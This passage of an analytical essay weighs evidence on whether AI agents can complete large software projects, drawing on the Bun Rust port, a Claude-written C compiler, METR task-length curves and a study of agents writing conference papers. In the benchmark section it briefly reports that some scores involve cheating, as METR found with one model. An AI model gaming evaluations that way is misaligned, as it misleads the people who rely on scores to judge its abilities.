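Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that can build Linux but can't replace GCC, so whether it succeeded depends on which of these was the task. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's gaps, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

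His account is less selective than most announcements, since it also covers earlier models in the Claude 4 series that he had given the same project. He reports that the first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. These results show rapid progress on one task, but not how the models would do on other software.

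Contamination is a greater concern here than with Bun. Sumner gave Claude the Zig code to translate, so nobody thought it was working from nothing. Carlini's agents couldn't look anything up, but the source code of several C compilers is public and was probably in the model's training data. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about a type of program that few people have written.

### What made these projects favourable

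Both projects had four features that many others lack.

| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | the Zig code | the rules of C and the behaviour of GCC |
| Reference program | the Zig version of Bun | GCC |
| Automatic tests | over 1 million checks, which work whatever language Bun is written in | existing test suites, and real programs to build |
| Work that divides | separate files, errors and tests | separate tests and, after a change to the harness, separate files |

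A change Carlini made during the project gives direct evidence that the reference program and the division of work mattered. When his agents first tried to build Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He kept the same model but changed the harness so that GCC compiled most of the files and the new compiler handled the rest, chosen at random. If Linux failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files, and eventually the new compiler could handle every file.

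Good tests aren't always enough, however. The compiler uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux, and the code for that stage has to fit within 32 kilobytes. This is a very clear test, but the compiler's own output was over 60 kilobytes, and Opus 4.6 never got it below the limit.

These features suggest a narrower class of tasks than "software projects of that size". It consists of ports and new versions of existing programs, where the original still runs, thorough tests exist and the work divides into small pieces. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds two more features, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the attempt will work. He thinks a team with the right engineer and tests is more likely than not to succeed.

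Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code of the C compiler. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner thinks rewriting and translating software are becoming tasks for AI, while design and stewardship are becoming more important for people. He draws the boundary in nearly the same place, though this is an expert's judgement and not a success rate.

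There may already be another success in this class. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a tool that checks code for certain errors. The tool is a port of an existing program and passes all the official tests for such tools. If Claude did most of the work, that would add to the evidence, though it would come from the same team and company.

Even if Bun and the C compiler were a random sample from this narrower class, two successes out of two would be consistent with a success rate as low as 16%. People chose these projects partly because they looked suitable, so the real uncertainty is greater.

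### What software benchmarks add

A benchmark can supply a list of tasks chosen before anyone knows the results, which these projects lack. But the tasks are much smaller: three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, roughly 300 times the length of the 20-hour tasks near the top of METR's range.

Extending METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 6,000 hours would give a success rate of about 2%. That figure is unreliable because it is so far outside the data, and Sumner used a newer model. The calculation also treats the port as one long task, which it wasn't. Dividing 6,000 hours by 1,448 files gives about four hours per file, including the later repairs. Benchmarks with tasks of a few hours may therefore be a reasonable guide to the pieces of a port, if tests catch the pieces that go wrong, but they are a poor guide to a project in which an early design decision affects everything that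 follows.

The way developers choose benchmark tasks also favours the models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that automatic grading restricts a benchmark to tasks where success is judged by measures fixed in advance. Their examples include 75 machine learning competitions and a set of seven research engineering problems. A high score on such tasks supports the claim with Dix's conditions, but not without them. METR found that results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work, which suggests that the conditions matter.

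Some scores also involve cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, or human help. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small language models. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's result, somebody prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early, so a user who leaves the agent alone should expect worse results.

### Six days of research without an automatic check

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on long tasks that no program could grade. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data unlike the data it was designed for.

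For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original paper's authors then graded it.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

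The main problems were in the research itself. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, then discarded them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Each agent used less than half of its model budget.

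The agents got feedback from a reviewing copy of the model, which read each draft and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections the authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the Bun port, a failed test usually pointed to a particular fault that Claude could fix. But an agent told by a reviewer that its paper has no original contribution still has to work out what to do next, and may have to start again.

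### What the two rejections support

Concluding from these failures that language models can't do long tasks without automatic checks would be just as mistaken. Two failures on two questions are consistent with a success rate as high as 84%, even if the questions had been a random sample.

The failures may also have other explanations. A fault in the harness made the agent lose some of its working context 14 times on one question and five times on the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the papers had similar weaknesses despite the difference. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have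 affected the study's design.

A further run tested whether the model or the harness caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's own harness, attempted one of the two questions and failed in many of the same ways. It used a better set of data but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. A fault in one harness is therefore less likely to explain the failures, though a stronger model might still do better. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in this kind of research, so the study couldn't fairly test the model that Sumner used for Bun.

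Comparing the papers directly with the Bun port would be misleading. The port used a different model, cost about 55 times each paper's model budget and had an expert supervising it, so the lack of automatic tests is only one of several differences. It is better to compare the engineering with the research within each run, because the same agent did both on the same budget. It did the engineering well and the research badly. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent using Opus 4.6 and the same harness built and released an iPhone app without help. These results suggest that deciding what is worth doing is harder for such agents than building it. They don't show how often an agent would fail at designing a large new program, which requires some of both kinds of work.

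### The verdict

The evidence supports three conclusions to very different degrees:

1. **Supported:** With an expert supervising, a language model in a suitable harness can port a program of half a million lines to another language when thorough tests already exist.
2. **Plausible:** Systems like this would complete most large ports that have the same four features and similar supervision.
3. **Untested:** Systems like this would complete most software projects that take three engineers a year, including new programs with no original to copy and no tests.

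The first needs only one success, and the Bun port is one. But "port" here can't mean an error-free version, because the faults found since May show that the new version still had errors when it passed the tests.

The second is reasonable because the original program and its tests give the model precise feedback, and dividing the work keeps each piece short. But nobody has published the results of a set of large ports chosen in advance, so "most" is still a guess. A company considering a port could follow Sumner's example and try a few files first. That would reveal some problems with little effort, but it wouldn't show how well the finished parts work together.

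The two rejected papers give some reason to doubt the third, but they are too few and too different from ordinary software projects to refute it. The Bun port gives it little support, because a new project would lack the features that made the port manageable.

### The next test

The test that would change the verdict most would withhold the original program and its tests from the agents but keep them for grading. Researchers could draw ten large programs at random from those in companies' private collections that have full documentation and thorough tests. Using private programs would reduce the risk of contamination. The agents would write each program from its documentation, with one engineer supervising for a fixed number of hours. The researchers would then run the hidden tests and have experienced users try the result.

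Most of these attempts should fail if the successes so far depended mainly on having a program to copy and tests to pass, and most should succeed if they reflected a broader ability to build software. Eight successes out of ten would make a success rate below 44% hard to believe, and ten failures would make a rate above 31% hard to believe. If each attempt cost as much as the Bun port, the ten would cost about $1.65 million, plus the engineers' time. Even ten successes wouldn't show that agents can work out what a client needs, because documentation still gives them more guidance than many new projects have at the start.
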